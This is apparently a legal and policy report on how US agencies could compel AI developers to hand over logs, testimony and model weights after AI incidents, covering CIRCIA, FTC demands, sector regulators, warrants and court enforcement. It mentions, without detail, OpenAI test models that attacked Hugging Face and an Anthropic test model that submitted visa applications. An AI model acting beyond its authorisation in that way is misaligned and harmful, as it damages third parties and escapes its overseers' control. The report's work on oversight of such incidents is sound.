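Companies have objected to CIRCIA since CISA published its proposal, arguing that it would cover too many companies, flood the agency with reports of minor incidents, overlap with other reporting rules, and collect sensitive information from the victims of attacks, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA estimated that its proposal would apply to more than 300,000 organisations. Reporting during an attack can also divert the people trying to stop it, since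 they are the best placed to write the report.

Early reports also contain mistakes and gaps, as OpenAI's first public statement on the July attack did. A confidential report sent to CISA that day might well have had the same faults.

CIRCIA handles this problem sensibly. The first report only has to include the information available at the time, and the company must promptly send an update when it learns something substantially new or different, until it tells CISA that the incident is over. An honest mistake in a report is not a crime. Officials can still learn from an incomplete report that something is wrong, which systems are affected and whom to call, and they need those facts before they need the cause. They should be more cautious about relying on a first report's explanation of why a model misbehaved.

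The complaint about overlap is stronger, because a developer could have to report one incident to CISA, California and New York under three different definitions. CIRCIA lets a company skip its report to CISA if it must send substantially similar information to another federal agency on a similar timetable. This exception applies only after CISA and that agency have signed an agreement, and it does not cover reports to states. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

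The large number of minor reports could cause CISA's staff to miss one that mentions an AI agent acting on its own. Such reports would be easier to find if the reporting form included a question about whether an AI system carried out the attack and, if so, which one.

### Legal protection for what companies share

CIRCIA gives companies reasons to report fully. The public cannot obtain the reports under freedom of information laws, nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a required report, and the report cannot be used as evidence in court. According to the U.S. Code, reporting also does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege. Regulators generally cannot take action against a company using information obtained solely from its report.

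These protections cover only the report. A customer can still sue over harm from the incident, and a regulator can still use its own powers to demand the original logs. The Act therefore removes one reason not to report an incident, without giving careless developers immunity.

The proposal gives a company that has missed its reporting deadline another reason to answer CISA's request for information within 72 hours. Its answer would get the same protection as a report. If the company waited for a subpoena instead, it would lose that protection, and CISA could pass what it learned to prosecutors or regulators.

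CISA can protect a victim that reports an incident and still warn others. It must review each report immediately and quickly share anonymous details of any continuing threat with those who need them. It has to hide the identity of the victim that reported, but it could still name the model that carried out the attack. When the model's developer is the victim, naming the model could reveal who reported, so CISA should decide in advance how to warn the model's other users.

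CIRCIA does not override the federal privacy law that protects users' messages. A developer could describe how a customer misused its model, but might need a different legal basis to hand over the customer's prompts.

CISA can already shield voluntary reports from public disclosure under an older programme for information about critical infrastructure. CIRCIA also extends its protections to voluntary reports, but its ban on lawsuits refers to required reports that follow the final rule, so a company that reports before the rule exists cannot be sure the ban applies.

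Geller reported in December that the government's shortage of information about threats could get worse if a key law expires. That law is probably the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a temporary law that lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress revived it. It protects companies from lawsuits for sharing "cyber threat indicators", which include methods of attack, security flaws and the harm they cause, if the companies first remove irrelevant personal information. Hugging Face could share an agent's attack code with other companies under this law. A complete agent trajectory would be harder to share, because much of it might not be necessary to describe the threat. If the law lapsed during an incident, lawyers might want to review even the attack code before anyone sent it, and other potential victims could lose hours they need to change their passwords.

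## The Federal Trade Commission and US sector regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, can demand records from an AI developer even if the developer has not reported an incident. It does not need a judge's approval, and this power does not expire. But the FTC must be investigating a possible breach of the laws it enforces or carrying out a study. Regulators of particular industries, such as bank supervisors, can inspect records without suspecting a breach, but mostly at the companies they supervise.

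### The FTC's two tools

A civil investigative demand is the FTC's form of subpoena. It can require documents, data, physical objects, written answers and testimony from anyone who may hold material relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice or an antitrust violation. The recipient does not have to be a suspect, so the FTC could also send one to a cloud host or a deployer.

A special report under section 6(b) of the FTC Act consists of a company's written answers about its business and conduct. The FTC (2025) says it can order these reports for studies that have no law-enforcement purpose. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes* (2023) excludes them from investigations of unfair or deceptive practices.

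| | Civil investigative demand | Section 6(b) special report |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Commission resolution and one commissioner's signature | The same |
| Deadline | Set in the demand | Set in the order, often 45 days |
| Meeting with staff | Within 14 days | The same |
| Petition to limit or quash | Within 20 days, or before the deadline if sooner | The same |
| If the company refuses | Court order, then contempt | Court order, plus a small daily penalty after a 30-day grace period |

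Under the U.S. Code, a commissioner must personally sign each demand, but the Commission can approve the resolution authorizing it long before an incident. In November 2023, the FTC approved a ten-year resolution for investigations of AI products and services. Unless a later Commission has withdrawn it, a commissioner could sign a demand to an AI developer on the day staff finished drafting it.

A demand for documents must allow a "reasonable period" to assemble them, but there is no minimum number of days. A demand for written answers only has to give a date. One demand can set several deadlines, so the FTC could ask for a list of affected accounts by the next day and the agent trajectories by the end of the week. Normal response times depend partly on policy. In 2017, for example, the FTC lengthened them where it thought this appropriate.

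The meeting with staff could be more useful in an emergency than the first batch of documents. The company has to bring someone who knows how its systems store and retrieve data, so officials could learn within a day or two which logs exist and how far back they go. Staff can then narrow the demand or reorder the requests. According to the FTC's advice to businesses, the company must also stop routinely deleting relevant records once it receives the demand.

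A petition suspends the deadline for the parts of the demand that the company challenges, but the rest remains due on time. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the Commission 40 days to rule. If the Commission misses that deadline, the petition is not automatically granted or denied, according to the FTC's *Revisions to Rules of Practice*.

Suppose a demand allows five days and the developer challenges all of it on day 4. The Commission could take until day 44 to rule, and if it then allowed three more days, the logs would be due on day 47. The commissioners control this stage, so they could also rule the morning after the challenge. Staff can reduce the risk of a long wait by requesting access to the weights separately, so that a dispute about weights doesn't delay the logs.

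If the developer still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal district court for an order. There is no automatic fine for ignoring a civil investigative demand, and the fine that eventually applies for ignoring a 6(b) order was less than $1,000 a day at 2025 rates, which is negligible for a large developer.

Developers face a greater risk if they answer dishonestly. They must swear that they have handed over everything the demand covers. The FTC cites a case in which a court sanctioned Amazon partly for wrongly withholding documents. One of Amazon's lawyers had signed an inaccurate certificate.

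A 6(b) order suits questions about the whole industry. In January 2024, the FTC ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to report within 45 days on partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. It published its staff report a year later. After an incident, it could set a much shorter deadline, and it would not have to suspect anyone of breaking the law. But it would need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act to question ten or more companies, as Commerce does for its surveys.

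### Logs, engineers and weights

A civil investigative demand covers most of the standard request. It can require the company to produce logs as electronic data, list the affected accounts in a written report, and have an engineer testify. If officials don't know which engineer to ask, they can list the topics and require the company to choose a witness, who must testify about what the company knows or can reasonably find out on those topics.

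The FTC's authority to demand the weights is uncertain, but it looks stronger than the government's authority under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. The FTC's rules let it require electronic media for "inspection, copying, testing, or sampling", and testing a model could include running it. Document inspections usually take place on the company's premises, which matches the supervised access in the standard request.

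A developer could reply that "testing" means checking that a disk is readable or a record is genuine. It could add that the FTC has a separate power to order access to a company's files, which the rules do not allow it to use in consumer protection cases. No court appears to have decided whether the FTC can run a developer's model.

### The 2026 investigation

The FTC investigated OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 for possible breaches of consumer protection law. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that an agency spokesperson confirmed the investigation on 30 September. Two weeks later, the agency demanded documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Curi's source said each demand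 was more than 50 pages long.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models attacked Hugging Face | 0 |
| 30 September | The FTC confirms its investigation | 71 |
| 14 October | The FTC sends demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | 85 |
| 26 October | The FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives | 97 |

Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify by 26 October, but that the FTC did not name them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

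Eighty-five days would be too long in an emergency, but the figure is a poor guide to how fast the FTC could act. It may not measure the agency's reaction to the break-in, because Walker wrote that the investigation had begun before OpenAI's announcement. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) dates the investigation only to "this summer". The deadlines in the demands are not public, so outsiders also cannot tell when the FTC expected to have the documents.

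The FTC also had little reason to hurry. It uses these demands to gather evidence for possible lawsuits, and a lawsuit about past conduct can start in October instead of July if the records survive. A 50-page demand that covers marketing and privacy takes longer to write, and much longer to answer, than a one-page demand for 72 hours of logs.

With the resolution in place, staff could draft a short demand, get a commissioner's signature and deliver it by hand within a day or two. Written answers could be due the next day and logs two or three days later. The total is two to five days if the developer cooperates, about the same as for an urgent demand under section 705. This is an estimate, because there seems to be no public example of the FTC obtaining an AI company's logs so quickly. Staff who have never used the power in a hurry may also be slow the first time.

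The trigger for a demand could cause more trouble than the deadline. Every demand must describe the suspected violation, and an AI agent's attack on another company is not obviously a consumer matter. Staff could argue that the developer misled its customers about its safeguards, or that poor containment caused consumers substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid. Either theory would probably be enough to open an investigation, but both would be harder to apply if a dangerous model had never left the laboratory and the developer had made no public claims about it.

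The FTC may get records faster by suing. It can ask a court to stop a company that it has reason to believe is breaking the law or is about to. In urgent fraud cases, judges have given the agency immediate access to a defendant's premises and records without warning the defendant. But the FTC would need evidence to persuade the judge, and that evidence may be in the logs it wants.

### Regulators that can inspect without a suspicion

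Several US regulators have examination powers or other continuing rights to information from companies in their industry.

| Regulator | Main reach | Time limit | When it could reach an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervisors | Banks and services performed for them | None fixed; examiners can ask for records on the spot | When the developer performs a covered service for a bank |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Brokers, investment advisers, exchanges and other registered firms | "Promptly", often within 24 hours | When the developer is itself a registered firm |
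| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Makers of vehicles and equipment, and operators of automated vehicles | Five days for serious crashes; otherwise the date in the order | When its model is part of a vehicle |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Makers of medical devices | Inspection at "reasonable times" | When it makes the device itself |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the reliability body it oversees | Users, owners and operators of the main power grid | One hour for some cyber incident reports; otherwise the date in the request | Rarely |

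Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examiners can inspect a registered firm's records at any time. When the SEC set rules for advisers' electronic records in 2001, it expected firms to produce them within 24 hours except in unusual circumstances, and often within a few hours. An investment adviser whose AI agent placed thousands of mistaken trades would therefore have to produce its trading records almost at once. Those records would show what the agent bought and sold, but they might not include the model's reasoning text.

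Selling shares to the public does not subject a company to these examinations. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors on the day the FTC demanded its executives' testimony. A listed developer must disclose information to its investors, and the SEC can subpoena it in an investigation, but examiners cannot visit to inspect its agents' logs.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order companies to file reports or answer questions under oath. Its standing order requires named carmakers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving and some driver-assistance systems. The original 2021 order gave them one day to report the most serious crashes, and a June 2025 amendment extended this to five days.

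The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can send a special order to one company about one problem, and it sets the deadline for a response. In July 2023, it gave Tesla 30 days to explain a setting that reduced the car's reminders to hold the steering wheel. NHTSA could demand an answer sooner, and at 2025 rates it could seek penalties of almost $28,000 a day for refusal, up to a limit of about $139 million. It treats software as vehicle equipment, so a developer whose model steered a car could receive such an order directly, though the agency would ask only about matters related to the vehicle.

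**Medical devices.** FDA inspectors can enter a device maker's premises at reasonable times and copy the safety records it must keep. They can also request some records before or instead of a visit. Device makers normally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury, or five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. If a hospital product uses another company's general-purpose model, the FDA would start with the product's maker. The FDA's quality rules generally do not apply to companies that supply only components, and a general-purpose model may count as a component.

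**Electricity.** Grid operators must report certain cyber incidents within an hour of identifying them, and FERC can require the information it needs to enforce reliability standards. If an AI agent shut down a substation, FERC could get the operator's control-system logs. Supply-chain rules set what grid operators must require of their suppliers but do not bind the suppliers. A developer with a very large data centre might count as a "user" of the grid, and FERC could then ask how much electricity it draws, but that would reveal very little about what its agents were doing.

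### When a bank's agent misbehaves

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent that runs on another company's model to handle customers' payment requests, and the agent starts sending money to the wrong accounts.

The supervisor can demand the bank's records immediately. Federal examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs, during or between scheduled examinations, and may question staff under oath. By the afternoon they could have the payment records, the agent's permissions, the prompts and outputs the bank stored, and a list of affected customers. They could also press the bank to switch the agent off, which would stop the payments before anyone knew why they had gone wrong.

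The supervisor can next turn to the bank's contract with its supplier. In 2023, the federal bank regulators advised banks to negotiate rights to audit their suppliers and obtain information from them. If the bank has those rights, the supervisor can press it to use them. But a developer that sells the same model to thousands of businesses on standard terms may not have agreed to any audit.

The supervisor could also approach the developer directly under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. The Act covers certain services performed for a bank "by contract or otherwise", including bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar functions. The supervisor may examine the performance of these services as if the bank were doing the work on its own premises. Supervisors have long used this power to examine the companies that process banks' transactions, and an AI agent that handles payments does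 much the same work.

The supervisor's authority is less certain when the developer runs the model on its own computers under a contract with the bank. The developer could argue that it sells a general tool and that the bank, which wrote the instructions and gave the agent access to the accounts, performs the banking work. This argument seems weak for a payments agent, because the model makes the decisions that a clerk would otherwise make. It would be stronger if staff used the model only to polish their emails.

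If the bank gets the model through a cloud service such as Amazon's Bedrock, where Amazon processes the data, the developer may not be performing a service for the bank. The supervisor would have a much better claim to examine Amazon, though Amazon might not cooperate fully. When Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia in 2019, the company reportedly let them read documents on its laptops but not take copies.

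The Act also limits the supervisor's examination to the performance of the service, which would include the logs of this bank's requests and probably the model's version and safeguard settings. The supervisor could argue for testing the weights too, since it could examine the model if the bank ran it on its own machines. But that argument applies only to the model the bank used, not to an unreleased model like the prototype in the July attack. The supervisor could not examine other customers' logs, and its access to training records would be doubtful.

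A dispute over any of these points could last longer than the incident. The supervisor has far more power over the bank than over its supplier, so it would probably rely on the bank to get answers. The FTC's consumer protection powers do not extend to banks, but because customers have lost money, it could send the developer a civil investigative demand. The two agencies would then be investigating the same failure, one through the bank and the other through the developer, and they should agree early which of them will ask for which records.

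A credit union's customers could be worse off because the federal credit union regulator no longer has a similar power to examine suppliers. Congress let that power expire at the end of 2001.

### No regulator for AI developers as such

All these examination powers are tied to particular activities, such as taking deposits, trading securities, making cars or medical devices, or running the grid. Training a large general-purpose model is not one of them. A developer comes under a sector regulator's authority when its model does regulated work, and usually only for that work. OpenAI's July tests involved no bank, vehicle, medical device or power station, so no sector regulator could have sent examiners to inspect the logs.

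The Trump administration took several steps on AI safety in autumn 2026, but none filled this gap. In late September, six AI companies signed an accord with the President on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. On 4 October, Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, but did not specify its powers, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes.

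The task force soon told AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix them. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, although Curi called the announcement an industry-wide "mandate". The administration has not publicly identified a law that would let it punish a company for failing to report an incident. Members of the task force may have such powers in their other jobs. For example, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, one of its leaders, can sign a civil investigative demand.

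*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches and other problems.

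Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the administration may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The securities industry already has one, FINRA, which can demand records from its member brokers and expel them if they refuse. This works because federal law requires most brokers to join. An AI equivalent could write similar rules, but unless Congress made membership compulsory, a developer could leave rather than hand over its logs.

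## US warrants, emergency disclosure and court enforcement

The FBI can get a warrant for evidence held by a company in any industry if a judge finds that the evidence probably relates to a crime. The company does not have to be a suspect. After Hugging Face reported the July attack, agents could have sought a warrant for the attacker's records as soon as they knew who held them. Criminal and intelligence investigators can also get the text of users' messages, which civil regulators mostly cannot get under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law.

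The times in this table are estimates for cases where officials already have the facts and the paperwork. They do not include the time the company takes to answer.

| Route | What it reaches | Who approves it | Time to issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | Evidence of a crime, including users' messages | A judge | Hours |
| Grand jury subpoena | Documents, testimony and basic account details | A prosecutor | Same day |
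| Court order for account records | Records about a customer, other than messages | A judge | One or two days |
| Preservation request | Nothing yet, but the provider must keep what it has | The agency itself | Minutes |
| National security letter | Names, addresses, length of service and billing records | A senior FBI official | One or two days |
| Foreign-intelligence order | Communications and stored data of foreign powers and their agents | The Attorney General and a special court | Days to weeks, or at once in an emergency |

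### Warrants and grand jury subpoenas

Judges can approve warrants by telephone or email. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court noted that judges in one jurisdiction had signed and returned warrants in under 15 minutes. But an affidavit explaining what hundreds of AI agents had done would probably take several hours to write.

Investigators need evidence of a crime to get a warrant, and that could be a bigger problem than the paperwork. Federal hacking law punishes people who deliberately break into computers, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the attack on Hugging Face. On 16 July, when the attacker was still unidentified, a judge would very likely have accepted that a criminal was behind it. By 21 July, OpenAI had announced that its own test had gone wrong, and a judge might have asked what crime anyone had committed. Investigators would not have to accept this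 explanation, but they would need facts that cast doubt on it. They may therefore find it easier to get a warrant before an AI incident is known to be an accident.

A warrant covers stored records. To watch a customer's conversations as they happen, investigators normally need a wiretap order, which is harder to get. If there is an immediate danger to life or a conspiracy against national security, a senior Justice Department official can authorise the interception at once and apply to a judge within 48 hours.

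A grand jury subpoena does not require probable cause. Prosecutors issue it in the name of a grand jury, a panel of citizens that investigates possible crimes, and can use it to demand documents or an engineer's testimony. Under *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), courts enforce it over a relevance objection if there is any reasonable possibility that the material will help the investigation. Prosecutors usually allow days or weeks for a response, but they can demand immediate production when someone might destroy the evidence.

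Grand jury secrecy could hinder warnings, because prosecutors cannot freely pass the material to an agency such as CISA. The secrecy rules make exceptions for foreign intelligence and for threats such as sabotage and terrorism, but an incident involving a malfunctioning AI agent may not fit any of them. A prosecutor who expects to share the records should use a warrant or ask the developer to provide a second copy voluntarily.

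California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, revealed around 1 October that he had subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation that includes the Hugging Face attack, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. The FTC sent its demands about two weeks later.

### Preserving evidence for 90 days

The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* allows a government body to require a communications or remote computing provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and a renewed request adds another 90. No judge has to approve the request, so an official could email it within minutes of learning which company was involved. Anthropic received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts in the second half of 2025.

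The duty covers "records and other evidence" in the provider's possession. An official could argue that this includes OpenAI's internal test logs, since OpenAI also runs a service for the public. The company could reply that the Act concerns only that service, and a developer with no outside users might not have to comply. The official should therefore also tell the company that a federal investigation is under way. Anyone who then destroys records to obstruct the investigation risks up to 20 years in prison.

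Civil liberties lawyers object to preservation without a judge's approval. Dincer and Mulvey (2019) wrote that the government was making email companies copy and keep private messages for up to six months without meeting any standard of suspicion. This objection is a good reason to name particular accounts when the records belong to users, but it is much weaker against a request for the logs of a developer's own tests.

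### Intelligence powers

The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval when it needs basic account information for an investigation into international terrorism or spying. The letter could help identify a foreign hacker who was using a model, but the FBI cannot use it to obtain prompts or outputs.

The government can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) to investigate foreign intelligence threats. It must normally show a special court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance immediately and apply to the court within seven days. A foreign spy service that stole a model's weights would be a suitable target. An AI system acting on its own would not be, because it is neither a foreign power nor an agent of one.

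Section 702 of FISA let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US providers without a separate court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the section expired on 12 June 2026, but that existing directives to providers remain binding until they run out. The FISA court's approval lasts until March 2027, according to EPIC, a privacy group. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, by 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to restore the section through the annual defence bill.

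### Messages and other records

The Stored Communications Act sets a different requirement for each kind of record. The government can use a subpoena to get a customer's name, address, session times, network address and payment details. It needs a court order to get other records about the customer, and the order must be based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. It needs a warrant to get the contents of messages up to 180 days old.

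As written, the Stored Communications Act lets the government obtain some older messages with a subpoena if it notifies the customer. But a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored email, and large providers now generally insist on one. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) propose a single rule requiring a warrant for all content.

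Civil agencies cannot get criminal warrants. The Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress this when it opposed an earlier version of that reform, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*. If the Stored Communications Act applies to AI services, the FTC could use a civil investigative demand, and the Commerce Department could use section 705, to learn who held an account, but probably not what that person typed. Either agency could ask the customer for the prompts or leave that part of the investigation to the FBI.

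### Does the Act cover chatbots?

*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that the Act applies to chatbot conversations, even though Congress wrote it for services that carry or store people's messages and a chatbot's user is talking to the service itself. For more than 20 years, courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications, and some have treated search queries, which look very similar to prompts, as the contents of those communications.

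Federal investigators have also acted as if they need a warrant. In 2025, they were trying to identify a child exploitation suspect who had told an undercover agent about his ChatGPT prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting Q from *Star Trek*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), they obtained a warrant that identified the account by those prompts and ChatGPT's replies. Pfefferkorn notes that the application cited the Act, but concedes that the agent may have reused a template. The method could help in an AI incident, when officials may have a piece of attack code but no account name, though it becomes harder to justify as the search covers more innocent users.

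Two court decisions point the other way. Bloomberg Law's *Snap, Meta Must Hand Social Media Posts to California Court* (2024) reports that a California appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Act did not protect data held by Snap and Meta, because the companies already used it for their own business. A developer that trains models on its users' conversations might lose the Act's protection for the same reason. The case then went to the California Supreme Court, so officials should check the ruling's current status before relying on it.

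On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted to keep sealed the ChatGPT conversations of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the Act as one of several reasons for secrecy. The judge was deciding whether court documents should be public, not whether an agency could subpoena a user's prompts, so her finding only slightly helps an agency that wants to do so.

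The Constitution may protect users' prompts even if the Act does not apply. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had carried out a search when they obtained a man's phone location data from Google, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Months of conversations with a chatbot could reveal at least as much as a few hours of location data. An official who needs users' prompts should get a warrant, because it satisfies the Act and protects the provider from lawsuits, and because writing the affidavit could take less time than arguing that a subpoena is enough.

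### Agent logs that no user wrote

The Act probably does not stop OpenAI from handing over the logs of its own tests. OpenAI gave the instructions and ran the agents, so there was no customer whose privacy the Act would protect. A grand jury subpoena could compel OpenAI to produce those logs, and so could a civil agency's demand if the legal conditions for making one were met. If the agents had copied other people's messages, investigators might still need a warrant to read those parts.

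The Act's protection is less clear when a customer gives an agent one instruction and the agent takes a thousand steps. The Act's rules for remote computing cover material created by "computer processing" of what a customer sent. A model's answers fit this description, and its tool calls arguably do too. But these rules apply only if the provider holds the material solely to store or process it for the customer, and has no permission to read it to provide other services. Developers' contracts differ on this, so the same kind of log could have different protection on a consumer plan and a business plan.

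No court appears to have decided whether a model's hidden reasoning counts as the contents of a communication. The reasoning may repeat much of what the user wrote, so investigators should treat it as content. Connection times and data volumes are probably ordinary records, and a developer could separate them from the trajectory and send them first. Lawyers at a panel described by Perkins Coie warned that when agents and plug-ins pass data through several companies, a court may find that the user had less reason to expect privacy.

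### Emergency disclosure is voluntary

Under an exception reproduced by FindLaw, a provider may give the government a customer's messages without a warrant if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The Act has a matching exception for other records. An official could describe the danger by telephone and receive the customer's prompts within the hour.

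The provider may also refuse an emergency request. OpenAI received ten in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It may have had good reasons for not disclosing data in the other nine cases, such as a request that named the wrong account, but officials cannot count on disclosure. OpenAI received 28 more requests in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

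The provider can also stay silent when nobody has asked for information. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, but did not alert the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not doing so.

The emergency exception requires danger to a person. An agent that threatened a hospital's equipment would qualify, but one that was only stealing data, as at Hugging Face, probably would not. Other exceptions might help. They allow a provider to disclose messages with the user's consent or when necessary to protect its own rights or property, but they don't require it to.

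### When the company refuses

Most disputes start with a telephone call, in which the company's lawyers may object that a demand is too broad. Officials can often get the urgent records the same day by postponing the rest. If negotiation fails, the company can ask a court to cancel or narrow a subpoena (a motion to quash). If the subpoena is administrative, the company can often wait instead for the agency to petition a court to enforce it.

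A court can act much faster than it does in ordinary litigation, as these cases show.

| Dispute | Type | Period measured | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter and a search warrant, 2023 | Urgent | Government's motion to full production | 7 |
| Apple and a locked iPhone, 2016 | Urgent at first | Court order to the government's withdrawal | 41, with no final ruling |
| OpenAI and 20 million chat logs, 2025–26 | Ordinary | First order to the district judge's decision | 59 |
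| Yahoo and foreign-intelligence directives, 2007–08 | Ordinary | Government's motion to the court's order | 156 |
| Elon Musk and the Securities and Exchange Commission, 2023–24 | Ordinary | Agency's application to his testimony | 364 |

The OpenAI dispute was between private parties. News organisations suing the company for copyright infringement wanted a sample of its users' conversations, and a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce it on 7 November 2025. OpenAI had offered to run search terms itself instead, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the magistrate judge refused to reconsider in early December, and *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The two months between the order and the district judge's ruling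 were tolerable in a copyright case, but would be far too long during an incident in which an AI agent was still acting.

In the Twitter case, a judge issued a warrant on 17 January 2023 for data from Donald Trump's account, with a deadline of 27 January. Twitter held the data back while it challenged an order not to tell him. Prosecutors went back to court on 2 February. On 7 February, the judge gave Twitter until 5 p.m. that day to comply, with a fine of $50,000 for the first day of delay that would double every day. Twitter finished on 9 February and owed $350,000. The fine after *n* days would have been:

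*$50,000 × (2<sup>n</sup> − 1)*

This fine doubles daily and comes to more than $819 million after two weeks. A large developer could ignore the small fixed fines in section 705, but not one that grows this fast. A judge can also jail a person who defies an order.

In a civil case, the government can ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for the same period. An order to stop deleting logs is easier to justify than one to hand them over, because nobody can undo the disclosure if the company later wins.

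An appeal does not suspend an order unless a court pauses it. A company usually cannot appeal a grand jury subpoena until it has disobeyed it and been held in contempt. If an order seeks the messages of a foreigner abroad, however, the provider may have 14 days to argue that disclosure would break the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. During that challenge, the provider must preserve the data but need not produce them unless the court finds that a delay would cause serious harm, such as danger to someone's life.

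If the government drafts its application before the developer refuses, it could plausibly get a hearing within a day or two and records within a week. This estimate comes from the Twitter case, where nobody disputed that the warrant itself was valid. A dispute over whether an agency may demand weights at all would probably take longer.

### Constitutional limits on the standard request

The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as individuals from unreasonable searches, but it does not require probable cause for every demand. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld subpoenas for a newspaper company's records because Congress had authorised the inquiry and the documents were relevant. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Court held that an agency may investigate just to check that a company is obeying the law. The demand must be within the agency's authority,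 reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry.

| Item | Main objection | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories and network logs for 72 hours | Too broad, or includes users' messages | Reasonable for the systems involved, with a warrant for users' messages |
| Affected systems and accounts | Customers' privacy | Usually allowed |
| Version, permissions and safeguards | Trade secrets | Allowed, with limits on who sees them |
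| An engineer's answers | Self-incrimination | The company has no such right, but the engineer does |
| Supervised access to the weights | Trade secrets, burden and risk of theft | Uncertain, and stronger for a few specified tests |

The government also has to leave time for a challenge. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which hotel owners could be jailed for refusing to show police their guest records on the spot, because it gave them no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before being penalized. Section 705 and the FTC's powers largely avoid this problem because the government has to go to court to enforce them. A new law that made it a crime not to hand over logs within an hour would be vulnerable, but giving the company 24 hours and access to a duty judge would make it much safer.

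The Court made an exception for closely regulated industries but had recognised only four: alcohol, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. AI development has no comparable history of regulation.

Police can also search without a warrant if waiting would endanger someone's life or let evidence disappear. If an agent were disabling equipment in a hospital, officers could enter the developer's premises and secure the machines. The search must go no further than the emergency requires, and it may be unlawful if officers had time to get a warrant by telephone. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), the Supreme Court let police keep a man out of his home for about two hours while they obtained a warrant. Officers could similarly keep staff away from a log server, but they would have to avoid locking out the engineers trying to stop the agent. They would also still need passwords and have to find out which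 of thousands of machines holds the logs.

### Trade secrets and protective orders

A trade secret does not give a developer a general right to refuse to hand over information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a pesticide maker objected to the government using and publishing its test data. The Supreme Court held that this could be a taking of property only if the law guaranteed confidentiality when the company submitted the data. A developer would therefore have a weak claim if officials inspected its safeguards in confidence, and a much stronger one if they broke a promise of secrecy and published the details. The usual remedy for a taking is money afterwards, not an order blocking the government in advance.

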